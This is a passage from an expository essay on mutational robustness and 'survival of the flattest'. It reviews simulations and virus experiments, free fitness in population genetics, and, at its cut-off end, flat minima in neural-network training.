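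They expect the effect in nature mainly in microbes. They cite estimates of roughly 10 to 100 for the product of population size and mutation rate per protein in typical bacterial proteins, and think it is probably much higher in many viruses. The product is probably too small for the effect in humans and other multicellular organisms. If protein networks behave like the small RNA network, where the effect levelled off when the product reached around 500, bacteria would get only part of the possible gain.

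### When the theorem guarantees extra robustness

van Nimwegen and colleagues wrote that a population's robustness is "typically larger" than the network's average, without proving when. Altenberg proves that it always is under three conditions:

- Mutation is symmetric, so that each genotype mutates into a neighbour as often as the neighbour mutates into it.
- Genotypes off the network have zero fitness.
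- Genotypes on the network differ in their robustness.

The proof uses the standard fact that the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is the maximum of xᵀAx/xᵀx over all nonzero vectors x. If every entry of x is 1, this expression is the unweighted average number of neighbours. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least this average, and the two are equal only if every genotype has the same number of neighbours.

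The conclusion can fail if mutation isn't symmetric. Suppose genotype A mutates only into B, and B mutates only into C, which is lethal. All of A's mutants survive and none of B's do, so the average survival rate across the two genotypes is one half. But B never mutates back into A, so the population ends up almost entirely B, which is less robust. In a milder example, mutation runs both ways but favours a genotype with few neutral neighbours, and the population's robustness is 0.652, compared with a network average of 0.667.

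In practice, some mutations are often more common than their reverse. In the enzyme experiment, 64 percent of the mutations changed A to G or T to C, and only 4.5 percent changed G to A or C to T. Bloom and colleagues ignored this when they interpreted their results in terms of a neutral network. Altenberg's proof doesn't guarantee that the theorem describes the experiment well, but the theorem still might, because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

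Altenberg also shows that the result is independent of the mutation rate only because the model has just two fitness values. He measures robustness as the share of the worst possible loss from mutation that the population avoids. If offspring carry at most one mutation and viable genotypes differ in fitness, this share rises with the mutation rate. This is closer to the competition between fitness peaks, where a higher mutation rate favours the broader peak.

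Robustness also requires mutants to resemble their parents. In a "house of cards" model, a mutation replaces the genotype with a random one. Every genotype then has the same prospects after mutating, so almost no robustness can evolve.

Like the rest of quasispecies theory, the theorem assumes an infinite population, but a string of only 100 bases has about 10⁶⁰ variants, far more than any real population could contain. Altenberg suggests that the theory may still hold if we group genotypes into classes. Bloom and colleagues do something like this when they sort proteins by how much more stable they are than they need to be.

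### Competition between networks

Two neutral networks can also differ in fitness, so the trade-off between replication speed and robustness applies here too. In *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding*, Wilke simulated competition between two groups of 62-base RNA molecules. One group folded into a shape that replicated at rate 1, and the other into a shape that replicated at rate 1.1 but tolerated fewer mutations. Each group started as half of a population of 1,000.

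If a fraction ν of mutations is neutral, averaged over the settled population, a network with replication rate r grows at about

Λ = r e^(−μL(1 − ν)).

Setting the two growth rates equal gives the error rate at which the slower shape takes over:

μ = ln(r₂/r₁) / [L(ν₁ − ν₂)],

where the slower shape is number 1. In the simulations, the switch came at about 0.02 errors per base, as the formula predicted. Working backwards, a difference of about 8 percentage points in the share of neutral mutations was enough to cancel a 10 percent advantage in speed. The formula worked for populations of several hundred or more but broke down in very small ones.

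In a harder test for the robust type, Wilke then let one shape fill the population, added a single molecule of the other, and repeated this 100 times at each error rate. Above 0.02 errors per base, single molecules of the slower, more robust shape took over about as often as their network's growth rate predicted. That rate could have been a poor guide to a newcomer's chances, because a newcomer has no cloud of mutants around it yet. By the formula, a newcomer with a 5 percent growth advantage has a 4.8 percent chance of taking over, so most fail, as they do when the advantage comes from faster replication.

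Long-run growth doesn't settle a short contest, however. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate*, point out that a population loses extra offspring while it is still moving into the well-connected parts of its network. They call the fraction that remains after this one-off loss the network's regularity. For a network of n genotypes it is

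1/(n Σ P_s²),

where P_s is again the settled share of genotype s. It equals 1 if the settled population is spread evenly, and it falls as the population concentrates on fewer genotypes. For the star it is 0.9, so a population that starts evenly spread ends up 10 percent smaller than one that starts with a third of its members at the centre. The starting point matters more for a single founder. One at the centre eventually has twice as many descendants as one at a leaf.

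Large networks can lose far more. Blundell and colleagues compared two networks of eight-letter strings with regularities of about 0.25 and 0.70. On the less regular one, the worst-placed founders had about a ten-thousandth as many descendants as the best-placed. Even if that network grew 1 percent faster than the other, it would need about 100 generations, averaged over founders, to overtake it. If the environment changes every few dozen generations, the more robust network may never catch up. In their simulations of the hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme, the more regular networks had the largest populations despite their lower growth rates.

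## Tests in digital organisms, viroids and RNA viruses

Experimenters can test survival of the flattest by making a fast-replicating type compete with a slower, more robust one at higher and higher mutation rates. If the slower type starts to win, that doesn't prove that robustness was the cause. The slower type might copy its genome more accurately and so have fewer mutations to survive. If the experimenters raise the mutation rate with a chemical, the slower type might also be better at keeping the chemical out of its genome, or at growing in cells the chemical has damaged.

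*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) sets two minimum conditions for a direct test: the outcome must depend on the mutation rate, and experimenters must estimate how much harm an average mutation does to each competitor.

### Digital organisms in Avida

Each program in Avida is written with a set of 28 possible instructions. It runs on its own simulated processor and copies itself into a new program, one instruction at a time. The copying instruction is designed to sometimes write the wrong instruction. Programs compete for processor time, so a program that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more offspring. Experimenters can set the error rate exactly, whereas with living organisms, as *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* points out, they can only measure it afterwards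 or raise it imprecisely with chemicals.

The 2001 experiment began with 40 ancestors. Each founded two populations, which evolved for 1,000 generations under conditions that differed only in mutation rate. Population A averaged 0.5 mutations per genome copied, and population B averaged 2. The A populations tended to end up replicating faster. In 12 of the 40 pairs, A replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as B, and in two of those more than ten times as fast, according to *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003).

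The experimenters made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. Each contest began with equal numbers of A and B in a population of 3,600. In every pair, A won at low mutation rates and B won at high ones. The rate at which the winner changed ranged from 0.88 to about 3.6 mutations per genome. For nine pairs, it fell between 0.5 and 2, the two rates at which the populations had evolved. For the other three, it was above 2, so B lost even at the rate it had spent 1,000 generations adapting to, perhaps because some B populations got stuck on poor peaks.

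The case for robustness as the cause is strong here because the experimenters fixed the error rate, so the programs couldn't win by evolving more accurate copying. Wilke and Adami also describe how to predict the switch without running a contest, by measuring each strain's average fitness separately at different mutation rates. As in the earlier growth-rate calculations, B should start to win where the two fitness curves cross, at about 1.25 mutations per genome for the pair they plot.

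It is less clear what makes a program robust. Wilke and Adami wrote that they didn't understand it well, even for organisms whose every instruction they could read. Extra non-coding instructions aren't necessary, because programs of fixed length also become more robust, usually while becoming slower. They seem to become robust by adding redundancy and dropping highly optimised functions. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, followed genomes as they adapted to a high mutation rate and found that the average harm from a single mutation fell. In many cases, up to 30 percent of mutations became harmless. The effects of different mutations also became more independent of each other, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weaker links between vital parts of the program.

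### Repeating the Avida contests

In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) reran the contests between the same 12 pairs. They used populations of 250 to 10,000 and mutation rates from 0.5 to 3 per genome in steps of 0.5, with six repeats of each combination. Each contest lasted 50 generations, which was usually enough for one type to take over.

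Avida can't measure how fast a program replicates until the program has run, so it first assigns a random provisional fitness, which staggers the start of a contest. Comas and colleagues noticed that the original experimenters had drawn one set of these numbers for each pair and reused it in every contest. When Comas and colleagues did the same, nine of the 12 pairs switched at the same rates as before, within the precision of their coarser steps. When they drew new numbers for every run, the average switching rate in populations of 3,600 rose from about 1.4 to 2.0. Eight pairs switched at a higher rate than in 2001, two at about the same rate and one at a lower rate. The last pair showed no clear pattern.

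Some pairs may not have switched at all. Comas and colleagues defined the critical rate as the midpoint between the last rate at which A won and the first at which B won. They tested rates in steps of 0.5, so a clean switch should give a value such as 0.75 or 1.25. But for some pairs they report exactly 0.5 or 3, the lowest and highest rates they tested, probably because the same type won at every rate. In populations of 3,600 with random starts, A apparently always won in two pairs and B in one. The A strains in those two pairs might still have lost at rates above 3. Even so, the original score of 12 out of 12 depended partly on the fixed starting conditions.

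Comas and colleagues concluded that slower replicators can win only at very high mutation rates, and they doubted that this could happen in viruses. Most of the estimates they collected for RNA viruses are about one mutation per genome or lower, such as 1.07 for vesicular stomatitis virus, 0.81 for poliovirus and 0.22 for HIV. They took the error threshold to be about 1. If that is right, a virus would lose its genetic information before robustness could give it an advantage.

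This argument has two weaknesses. First, error thresholds depend on the fitness landscape, so one estimated from viruses needn't apply to Avida, where programs still competed successfully at a rate of 3. Second, the switching rate depends on the gap in speed, and the original experimenters had picked the 12 pairs for their large gaps. Wilke and Adami work through an example in which A replicates 10 percent faster than B, but the share of viable offspring falls as e^(−0.4U) for A and e^(−0.2U) for B, where U is the number of mutations per genome. The two are level at

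U = ln(1.1)/(0.4 − 0.2) ≈ 0.48.

If A were 50 percent faster, the same formula would give about 2.0. Two virus strains with similar replication rates could therefore switch competitive rank well below one mutation per genome.

### Early virus experiments and the viroid test

For years, the best-known evidence from a living system was an experiment on vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), a relative of the rabies virus. De la Torre and Holland found that one strain could take over its parent population if it started as a tenth of the mixture, but not if it started as a thousandth. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*, a later review, cites early VSV experiments as showing that a complex population can suppress a fitter variant. Wilke and Adami thought the evidence weak. The strain might have failed by chance when it was rare, or its fitness might have depended on how common it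 was, which quasispecies theory doesn't allow for. The experiment also didn't vary the mutation rate, so it couldn't show the reversal the theory predicts.

In *The fittest versus the flattest*, Codoñer, Daròs and colleagues (2006) compared two species of viroid, which are plant pathogens made of a small piece of RNA that codes for no proteins. One species replicated quickly and varied little, while the other replicated slowly and varied a lot. According to a summary by Sanjuán and colleagues, the slow species improved its fitness relative to the fast one in plants exposed to UVC light, which damages genetic material.

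This fits survival of the flattest, but robustness isn't the only possible explanation. The slow viroid could be highly variable because its mutants survive or because it makes more copying errors, and only the first would be evidence of robustness. The two species also differ in many other ways, and one might cope better with irradiated plant cells for reasons unrelated to mutation. An improvement in relative fitness is also weaker evidence than a change in which species wins.

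### Vesicular stomatitis virus under mutagens

Some antiviral treatments, known as lethal mutagenesis, raise a virus's mutation rate until it produces too few working copies to survive. Ribavirin, a drug for hepatitis C, works partly this way. Such mutagens suit tests of survival of the flattest because experimenters can change the mutation rate by changing the dose. But viruses can also resist mutagens in other ways. Sanjuán and colleagues cite a poliovirus that evolved more accurate copying under ribavirin, and resistant viruses whose copying enzyme incorporated less of the mutagen. Any test that uses mutagens has to rule out these other forms of resistance.

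Sanjuán and colleagues compared two populations of VSV that differed at 54 positions in the genome. Population A came from an artificial genome assembled from several isolates, and population B from a natural isolate with a long history in the laboratory. The researchers grew descendants of one virus from each population in hamster kidney cells for about 100 generations, without mutagen. Average fitness did not change over another 50 generations, which suggests that both populations had settled on their fitness peaks.

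They then measured how each population responded to mutation:

| Measure | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in log fitness among 1,000 viruses | 2.05 | 0.23 |
| Mutations per 10,000 bases, no mutagen | 1.35 | 2.91 |
| Mutations per 10,000 bases, after 5-fluorouracil | 7.09 | 9.55 |
| Estimated harmful mutations per generation | 0.062 | 0.112 |
| Estimated average fitness cost of a harmful mutation | 44% | 6% |

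In the first two rows, B's members were more alike in fitness than A's but more varied genetically. The similarity in fitness could mean that B mutated less or that its mutations did less harm (robustness). B's greater genetic variety rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, whereas robustness fits both observations.

The last two rows come from a separate experiment. The researchers started 24 lineages from each population and repeatedly regrew each lineage from a single patch of infected cells, chosen at random. Because so few viruses survived each round, selection could remove few harmful mutations. After about 25 generations, A's lineages had lost much more fitness than B's. The estimated number of harmful mutations didn't differ significantly between A and B, but the fitness lost per mutation did.

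For the competitions, the researchers put about 100 infectious particles of each population into the same dish and repeated this 12 times at each dose. Without a mutagen, A won. B did steadily better as the dose of 5-fluorouracil increased, and it overtook A at roughly 30 micrograms per millilitre. B's relative fitness also rose with the dose of a second mutagen, 5-azacytidine. The trend was the same but weaker when the researchers took four individual viruses from each population and made them compete in pairs.

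To see whether the best individuals alone could explain the result, they also ran 1,000 simulated contests based on the fitness measurements from single viruses. The simulations predicted that A would win. In the real contests, A won without a mutagen but not at high doses.

#### Did B exclude the mutagen?

Sanjuán and colleagues sequenced both populations after three rounds of growth in a high dose of 5-fluorouracil. B still had more mutations than A, so they concluded that a difference in how well the populations kept the drug out couldn't explain B's success.

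This check is weaker than it looks because sequencing finds only the mutations that remain after selection. If B is more robust, it keeps more of the mutations it acquires, so A could have acquired as many as B, or more, and lost most of them. The count also rose about fivefold in A and only about threefold in B, so B may have kept some of the drug out. The experiment with 24 lineages is stronger evidence for robustness because it used no mutagen. The similar trend with a second drug also makes resistance specific to 5-fluorouracil less likely. Sanjuán and colleagues acknowledge that tolerance of chemically stressed cells might have helped B, but this wouldn't explain the other differences between the populations.

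#### A possible short-term advantage

B's advantage might also be temporary. Wilke and Adami discuss a 1966 result by Kimura and Maruyama. If every mutation is harmful, a settled population's average fitness is e^(−U) times that of its best genotype, however much harm each mutation does. Severe mutations cause more damage, but selection removes them sooner. By this reasoning, B's milder mutations would give it no lasting advantage if both populations had the same number of mutations.

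Sanjuán and colleagues take their result to contradict this formula. But the formula describes settled populations, and the competitions lasted about two days at most. Suppose a population starts without mutations, each new harmful mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s, and no mutation reverses another. After t generations, average fitness as a fraction of the best genotype's is then

exp(−U[1 − (1 − s)^t]).

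Suppose there is one harmful mutation per copy. If each mutation reduces A's fitness by the estimated 44 percent, A's average fitness would fall to about 40 percent of the best after four generations. B, which loses 6 percent per mutation, would still be at about 80 percent. Given enough time, both would settle at 37 percent. B may therefore have won a short contest partly because its damage built up more slowly, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that it had the higher long-run growth rate Λ.

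The advantage could last longer if the mutation-free viruses died out, which is a real possibility when each side starts with 100 particles and the dose is high. The population would then keep its accumulated mutations, and having milder ones would be a permanent benefit. A longer competition in a large population would help to separate the two explanations.

The experiment used only one pair of populations. B was already robust when the competitions began, and it hadn't become so under a mutagen. The researchers hadn't identified which differences in its genome made it robust. They showed that a high mutation rate can favour an existing robust type, but left open whether the mutagen could make a fragile virus evolve into a robust one. The result still suggests a risk in lethal mutagenesis, because a dose that fails to eliminate the virus could help its most robust variants take over.

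### When steep populations beat flat ones

All the tests so far assume that a harmful mutation is simply a loss to the parent's line. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2014), in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated a world in which this isn't true. Strings of 50 RNA bases sit on a grid and fold into shapes. A string with one particular shape can copy another string that binds to it if there is an empty space nearby. How well a string reproduces therefore depends on its neighbours rather than on an assigned fitness.

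They gradually raised the mutation rate until the population could survive an error rate of 1.5 percent per base, at which 53 percent of copies contain at least one mutation. In the quasispecies they studied most closely, only 6 percent of the central sequence's single mutants could still sustain replication, compared with an average of 33 percent for random sequences capable of replication. This is contrary to the usual theory, which predicts a flat quasispecies.

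The mutants that couldn't reproduce were useful. About half of the central sequence's single mutants were "helpers", which copy other strings but which no string can copy. Since offspring appear next to their parents, helpers mostly copied the central sequence and its close relatives. Mutants further from the centre tended to be "stallers", which bind to competing strings without copying them. None of the central sequence's single mutants were parasites, which use other strings to reproduce and copy nothing themselves. When Colizzi and Hogeweg removed the helpers, the population died out.

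In eight repetitions, six populations evolved to be steep and two to be flat. When each steep population competed with each flat one, the steep population won 11 of the 12 contests. In the other contest, the mutation rate was close to the highest that the steep population could survive. The flat populations lost even though their members that could still reproduce replicated faster on average.

The growth-rate calculation assumes that a genotype's fitness is independent of which other genotypes are present. These results show that its conclusion can reverse when that assumption fails, but they don't refute the calculation itself. The helpers also depended on local reproduction, since mixing the population drove it to extinction. Without such interactions, space can favor the flat type instead. Colizzi and Hogeweg cite earlier work in which spreading the standard model over space widened the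 range of mutation rates at which the flat type won.

Viruses may sometimes violate the assumption too, since several genomes can share a cell and use each other's proteins. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* mentions dengue viruses with defective genomes that remained common for long periods, which would be hard to explain if each genome had to rely on its own proteins. We don't know how often such interactions are strong enough to let a steep population outcompete a flat one.

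A changing environment can also favour mutants that differ from their parents. Colizzi and Hogeweg cite a predator–prey simulation in which prey evolved towards less robust genotypes because changing phenotype quickly helped them avoid recognition. In *Fluctuating environments*, Avida populations in changing conditions evolved genotypes whose mutants had a wider range of phenotypes, although purely harmful mutations remained uncommon. A population can therefore keep most of its fitness under mutation without keeping the same phenotype, so robustness of fitness and robustness of phenotype need to be measured separately.

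### Neural networks that copy their own genotypes

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) put neural networks through mutation and selection. A separate, fixed network translated each network's 100-bit genotype into the computer code for its layers and training settings. Each network then learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of bits. Its accuracy on new digits determined its expected number of offspring. Mutations were the errors it made in copying its own genotype, and offspring died if their code didn't run.

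In their main experiment, Shvartzman and Ram followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Lethal mutations became rarer, neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common, and average mutational robustness rose. They present this as evidence of survival of the flattest.

The evidence is less direct than in Avida or VSV, because no slower, more robust type competed against a faster, more fragile one. Robustness also rose together with fitness, not at its expense. The researchers had no matching population that evolved at a fixed low mutation rate, so we can't tell how much heavy mutation contributed to the increase in robustness.

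The timing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy mutation drove the rise in robustness. The networks made between 2 and 7 errors per copy in the first 15 generations but only 0.04 by the end, so we would expect the clearest increase near the beginning. But robustness fluctuated during the first 270 generations and rose markedly only from about generation 1,350. At least one successful lineage already had an error rate below 0.02 by generation 805, well before that rise.

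The networks mainly dealt with mutation by copying more accurately. Some genotypes that spread were 0.01 to 0.07 percent less accurate on digits but had mutation rates 1.8 to 13 percent lower. One mutant moved a layer from the copying task to the digit task, which raised its accuracy on digits from 93 to 96 percent, but its error rate jumped to 5.5 and only about 6 percent of its offspring survived. One of those offspring reversed the change through further mutations, and its descendants prospered. Selection here favoured fidelity over performance, which someone who measured only how many offspring survived could easily mistake for selection for robustness.

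Shvartzman and Ram had also built some robustness into the system before evolution began. They trained the translating network with random changes to the genotypes, so that small copying errors would often have little or no effect on the resulting code. Selection could then increase this tolerance.

The networks also didn't inherit their parents' trained weights. Each started with random weights and learned both tasks by gradient descent, so a mutation could change its layers or training settings but couldn't slightly change what its parent had learned. The flatness that evolved was a property of the 100-bit genotype, and the experiment didn't measure whether the trained weights were in flat regions of the loss.

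## Free fitness and Boltzmann-like distributions in population genetics

When mutations are rare enough, one genotype at a time takes over the population, and on a neutral network the population spends equal time at each. When genotypes differ in fitness, it spends longer at the fitter ones, and Sella and Hirsh (2005) worked out how much longer in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*. In a standard model, the long-run probability of finding the population at genotype i is

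P_i ∝ exp(2N_e F_i).

Here F_i is the natural logarithm of the genotype's fitness. N_e is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population whose genotype frequencies fluctuate by chance as much as those of the real one.

In physics, the Boltzmann distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. In population genetics, log fitness takes the place of −E, and 1/(2N_e) takes the place of kT, where N_e is the effective population size. A small population therefore behaves like a system at high temperature and spends much of its time away from the fittest genotypes.

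### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose all N individuals have genotype i, and each offspring has probability μ_ij of mutating to genotype j. About Nμ_ij such mutants arise per generation. If each has probability φ_ij of taking over, the population moves from i to j at rate Nμ_ij φ_ij.

Now imagine a large number of separate populations, with a share P_i of them at genotype i. These shares stay constant if, for every pair of genotypes, as many populations move from i to j as from j to i:

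P_i μ_ij φ_ij = P_j μ_ji φ_ji.

This condition is called detailed balance. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the mutation rates cancel and P_j/P_i = φ_ij/φ_ji.

The Moran model, in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, has an exact formula for φ. If genotype j has r times the fitness of genotype i, then

φ_ij = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N).

Dividing this by the probability of the reverse takeover gives r^(N−1). In a population of 1,000, for example, a mutant that is 0.1 percent fitter than the rest takes over with probability 0.00158, while a mutant back to the less fit genotype takes over with probability 0.00058. Both usually die out, but the population spends 2.7 times as long at the fitter genotype. With 10,000 individuals, it spends about 22,000 times as long there.

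Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012) showed in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* that the exponential form also holds outside the Moran model. The argument assumes that detailed balance holds with and without selection, and that a mutant's chance of taking over depends only on population size and the ratio of the two fitnesses. Let ψ(r) be the factor by which selection favours a genotype that is r times as fit as another. For three genotypes, the factor from the first to the third must equal the factor from the first to the second times the factor from the second to the third, so ψ(r₁r₂) = ψ(r₁)ψ(r₂). Therefore ψ(r) must be a power of r, which is an exponential in log fitness.

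The exponent is N − 1 in the Moran model and approximately 2(N − 1) in the Wright–Fisher model of haploids, where a new generation replaces the whole population at once. Offspring numbers vary more in the Moran model, which makes its effective size about N/2, so 2N_e is a good approximation for both. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* (Khatri and Goldstein, 2015) uses about 4N_e for diploids, which carry two copies of each gene.

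The Wright–Fisher model doesn't satisfy detailed balance exactly. But Manhart and colleagues calculated that the exponential form is still a good approximation, with an error of at most 5 percent in the logarithm of ψ, even when one genotype is ten times as fit as another.

Once populations reach the stationary distribution, detailed balance makes every kind of uphill takeover as frequent as its reverse, so beneficial and harmful takeovers are equally common. Sella and Hirsh note that this contradicts a basic claim of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, that most takeovers are slightly harmful.

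### Counting genotypes

Selection acts on phenotypes, and many genotypes can share one. If Ω genotypes produce a phenotype with log fitness F, we add up their probabilities to get

Ω exp(2N_e F) = exp(2N_e Φ), where Φ = F + ln Ω/(2N_e).

Φ is the free fitness of the phenotype, and ln Ω is its sequence entropy. The most common phenotype has the highest free fitness but may not have the highest fitness.

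Suppose one phenotype has 1,000 genotypes and a log-fitness advantage of 0.001 over another that has 1,000,000. If we set the second phenotype's log fitness to zero and assume that these are the only two phenotypes, the formula gives:

| N_e | Φ, 1,000 genotypes | Φ, 1,000,000 genotypes | Time spent at the fitter phenotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00445 | 0.00691 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.00215 | 0.00230 | 29% |
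| 4,000 | 0.00186 | 0.00173 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 0.00169 | 0.00138 | 96% |

The two phenotypes are equally common when 2N_e × 0.001 = ln 1,000, or N_e ≈ 3,450. Below that size, the less fit phenotype is more common. Each of its genotypes is still less probable than each genotype of the fitter phenotype, but there are a thousand times as many of them. With the diploid factor of 4N_e, the phenotypes would be equally common at N_e ≈ 1,730.

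Khatri and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to a protein that controls a gene by binding to DNA. In their model, each position where the protein meets the DNA either matches or doesn't, and fitness is highest when every position matches. Suppose there are 20 positions and r mismatches reduce log fitness by 0.0005r² (I invented these numbers, and I ignore the model's limit on how many mismatches are viable). There is one way to have no mismatches, 20 ways to have one, and 190 ways to have two. The most likely number of mismatches falls from 8 when N_e is 10 to 4 when it is 100 and 1 when it is 1,000.

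In the full model, too many mismatches are fatal. Small populations are closer to that limit, so when two of them evolve separately, their hybrids become inviable sooner. This might help explain why cichlid fish in Lake Malawi, with effective populations of 100 to 10,000, become reproductively isolated within 1 to 10 million years, while chickens can still hybridise with guineafowl after about 55 million. But fish and birds differ in many other ways, and Khatri and Goldstein describe the evidence for an effect of population size as indirect.

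### Iwasa's earlier formulation

Yoh Iwasa introduced free fitness in 1988 in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution*. In *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation*, McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014) count at least seven independent proposals in the late 1980s and early 1990s, including Iwasa's, for models in which beneficial, neutral and harmful mutations take over a population one at a time. Sewall Wright had earlier found a related formula, in which the frequencies of gene variants in a population of finite size N follow a distribution proportional to average fitness raised to the power 2N, as de Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*.

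The quantity that always increases is defined for a whole probability distribution over genotypes:

Σ P_i F_i − (1/2N_e) Σ P_i ln P_i.

The first term is average log fitness, and the second is larger when the distribution spreads over more genotypes. Under the model's assumptions, their sum never decreases, and it reaches its maximum at the Boltzmann-like distribution. A single population can still often lose fitness, because this result applies to the probabilities, or to a large collection of populations that evolve independently.

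### A preference that doesn't need robustness

Free fitness depends on the number of genotypes but not on how they are connected. Once the mutation rates cancel, the number of a genotype's mutants that survive makes no difference, as long as the population can eventually get from any genotype to any other. As on the star-shaped network, copies of the current genotype replace the mutants that die.

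This preference can even oppose robustness. For example, two equally fit neutral networks might share a genotype space. One is a ring of four genotypes, each with two neutral neighbours. The other is a chain of ten, in which the two end genotypes have one neutral neighbour and the rest have two, so no genotype on the chain is more robust than one on the ring. If mutations are rare but occasionally carry a population from one network to the other, the population spends 10/14, or 71 percent, of its time on the chain, because the chain has more genotypes. A large population with frequent mutations favours the ring. By the eigenvalue theorem, its members average 2 neutral neighbours on the ring and only about 1.92 on the chain, so the population on the ring grows faster.

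The two effects also respond differently to population size and mutation rate. A larger population reduces the weight of sequence entropy but makes selection for robustness on a neutral network more effective. As long as mutations remain rare, doubling the mutation rate makes the population move between genotypes twice as fast without changing the Boltzmann-like distribution. Survival of the flattest, by contrast, depends on a high mutation rate.

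The effects of genotype number and robustness could be hard to separate in nature, because phenotypes with many genotypes often have more robust genotypes too. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) report in *From genotypes to organisms* that the number of genotypes per phenotype often varies over many orders of magnitude, and they stress that this bias affects which variants mutation produces. Finding that organisms use phenotypes with many genotypes is therefore not enough to show that survival of the flattest is the cause.

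### When the formula fails

The formula requires each mutant to take over or disappear before the next one arises. Manhart and colleagues cite a condition that allows at most about 1/(N ln N) mutations per copy of the whole sequence. McCandlish and Stoltzfus give a much stricter rule of thumb for diploids, that 8N²u must be far below 1, where u is the mutation rate for the sequence. A neutral mutant that takes over needs about 4N generations, and under this rule another mutation is unlikely to arise in that time. The condition that Manhart and colleagues cite is weaker because most mutants disappear quickly.

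For a population of 3,450, the weaker condition allows about 4 mutations per 100,000 copies, while the stricter one requires far fewer than 1 per 100 million. McCandlish and Stoltzfus consider it a major open question how well such models describe natural populations. Manhart and colleagues exclude viruses from their model, so the formula doesn't apply to the main natural systems in which biologists have tested survival of the flattest.

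Biased mutation is easier to handle, provided that evolution without selection still satisfies detailed balance. The probability of a genotype is then exp(2N_e F) multiplied by its probability under mutation alone. Suppose that at each site mutation from G or C to A or T is twice as likely as the reverse. Under mutation alone, a genotype with ten more A or T sites than another is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. If every genotype of the smaller phenotype in the earlier example had this advantage over those of the larger one, it would cancel the thousandfold difference in the number of genotypes.

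This product has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, with the distribution under mutation alone as the prior, F in place of minus the loss, and 2N_e in place of the number of training examples. De Vladar and Barton point out a similar link with the Metropolis algorithm, which statisticians use to sample from complicated distributions. Mutation, selection and chance together produce the same kind of distribution as this algorithm, which proposes random changes, accepts every improvement, and accepts a worse state with probability equal to the ratio of its score to the current state's.

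However, detailed balance fails if mutation favours one direction around a cycle of genotypes. The population can still have a stationary distribution, but it keeps circulating around the cycle, and we can't calculate the distribution from fitness and genotype counts alone. According to de Vladar and Barton, detailed balance can also fail in Wright's theory when fitness depends on how common each type is, or when recombination or migration is about as strong as selection. They add that evolutionary trees show departures from detailed balance in real genomes, such as changes over time in the proportion of G and C bases.

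Changing environments are a further problem because the formula assumes that fitnesses stay constant long enough for the population to reach the stationary distribution. Without selection, each site changes at the mutation rate, for example once every 100 million generations on average. Selection can speed up beneficial changes, but a population may still need a very long time to spread over a large set of neutral genotypes.

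*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* objects to treating population size as an inverse temperature for a related reason. The distribution depends only on the product of population size and a factor that may vary with the environment, so population size and inverse temperature are interchangeable only while the environment stays the same. The paper also compares Sella and Hirsh's model to an ideal gas, on the grounds that the model ignores interactions between mutations. But the derivation above allows each genotype to have any fitness, so mutations within the sequence can interact in any way.

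### Current use on additive landscapes

If a population has reached the stationary distribution, biologists can use the formula to infer fitness from how common different sequences are. Manhart and colleagues mention the DNA sites where regulatory proteins bind in yeast as one application. If two sequences would be equally common under mutation alone, but one is ten times as common as the other, their log fitness differs by ln 10/(2N_e). With an N_e of a million, that is about one part in a million, which would be very hard to measure in a growth experiment.

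Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, studies how many genotypes lie near the top of an additive landscape, where each site contributes to fitness independently. The usual bell-curve approximation is badly wrong there and predicts genotypes fitter than the best possible one. Kinney finds that the logarithm of the number of genotypes rises roughly as the per-site shortfall from maximum fitness raised to a power α. In an idealised case α is 1/2, and in landscapes fitted to measurements of a bacterial promoter and a small protein domain it is about 0.40. Because α is below 1, the number of genotypes grows extremely fast just below the peak.

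(Kinney uses "free fitness" for the logarithm of the sum of exp(2N_e F) over all genotypes, which is 2N_e times the maximum of the quantity that always increases.)

Combining this power law with the Boltzmann-like weights gives an expected shortfall in fitness proportional to N_e^(−1/(1 − α)). Doubling the population therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter when α is 1/2, and to a little under a third when α is 0.40. The estimates of 0.40 come from promoter activity and the protein domain's antibody binding, so they would apply to evolution only if reproductive success depended on those properties in a similar way.

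## How the noise in gradient training selects among minima

Like a population with rare mutations, gradient training occupies one point at a time, but each step follows a noisy estimate of the slope. There are three main explanations for why it might end in flat minima. The weights can't settle in a steep valley when the steps are long, noise can carry them over a valley's rim, and noise can also push them slowly along a connected set of zero-loss solutions. These mechanisms involve different measures of flatness, and the slow drift can also lead to sharper solutions.

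### A model with two weights

A very small network is enough to show both instability and drift. It multiplies its input by b and then by a, and it should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

Every point where ab = 1 has zero loss, so the solutions form a curve. At each point on this curve, the Hessian has curvature a² + b² across the curve and zero along it, so every solution is degenerate. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of these curvatures, is therefore a² + b². It equals 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the network computes the same function at both points.

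### Steps too long to settle

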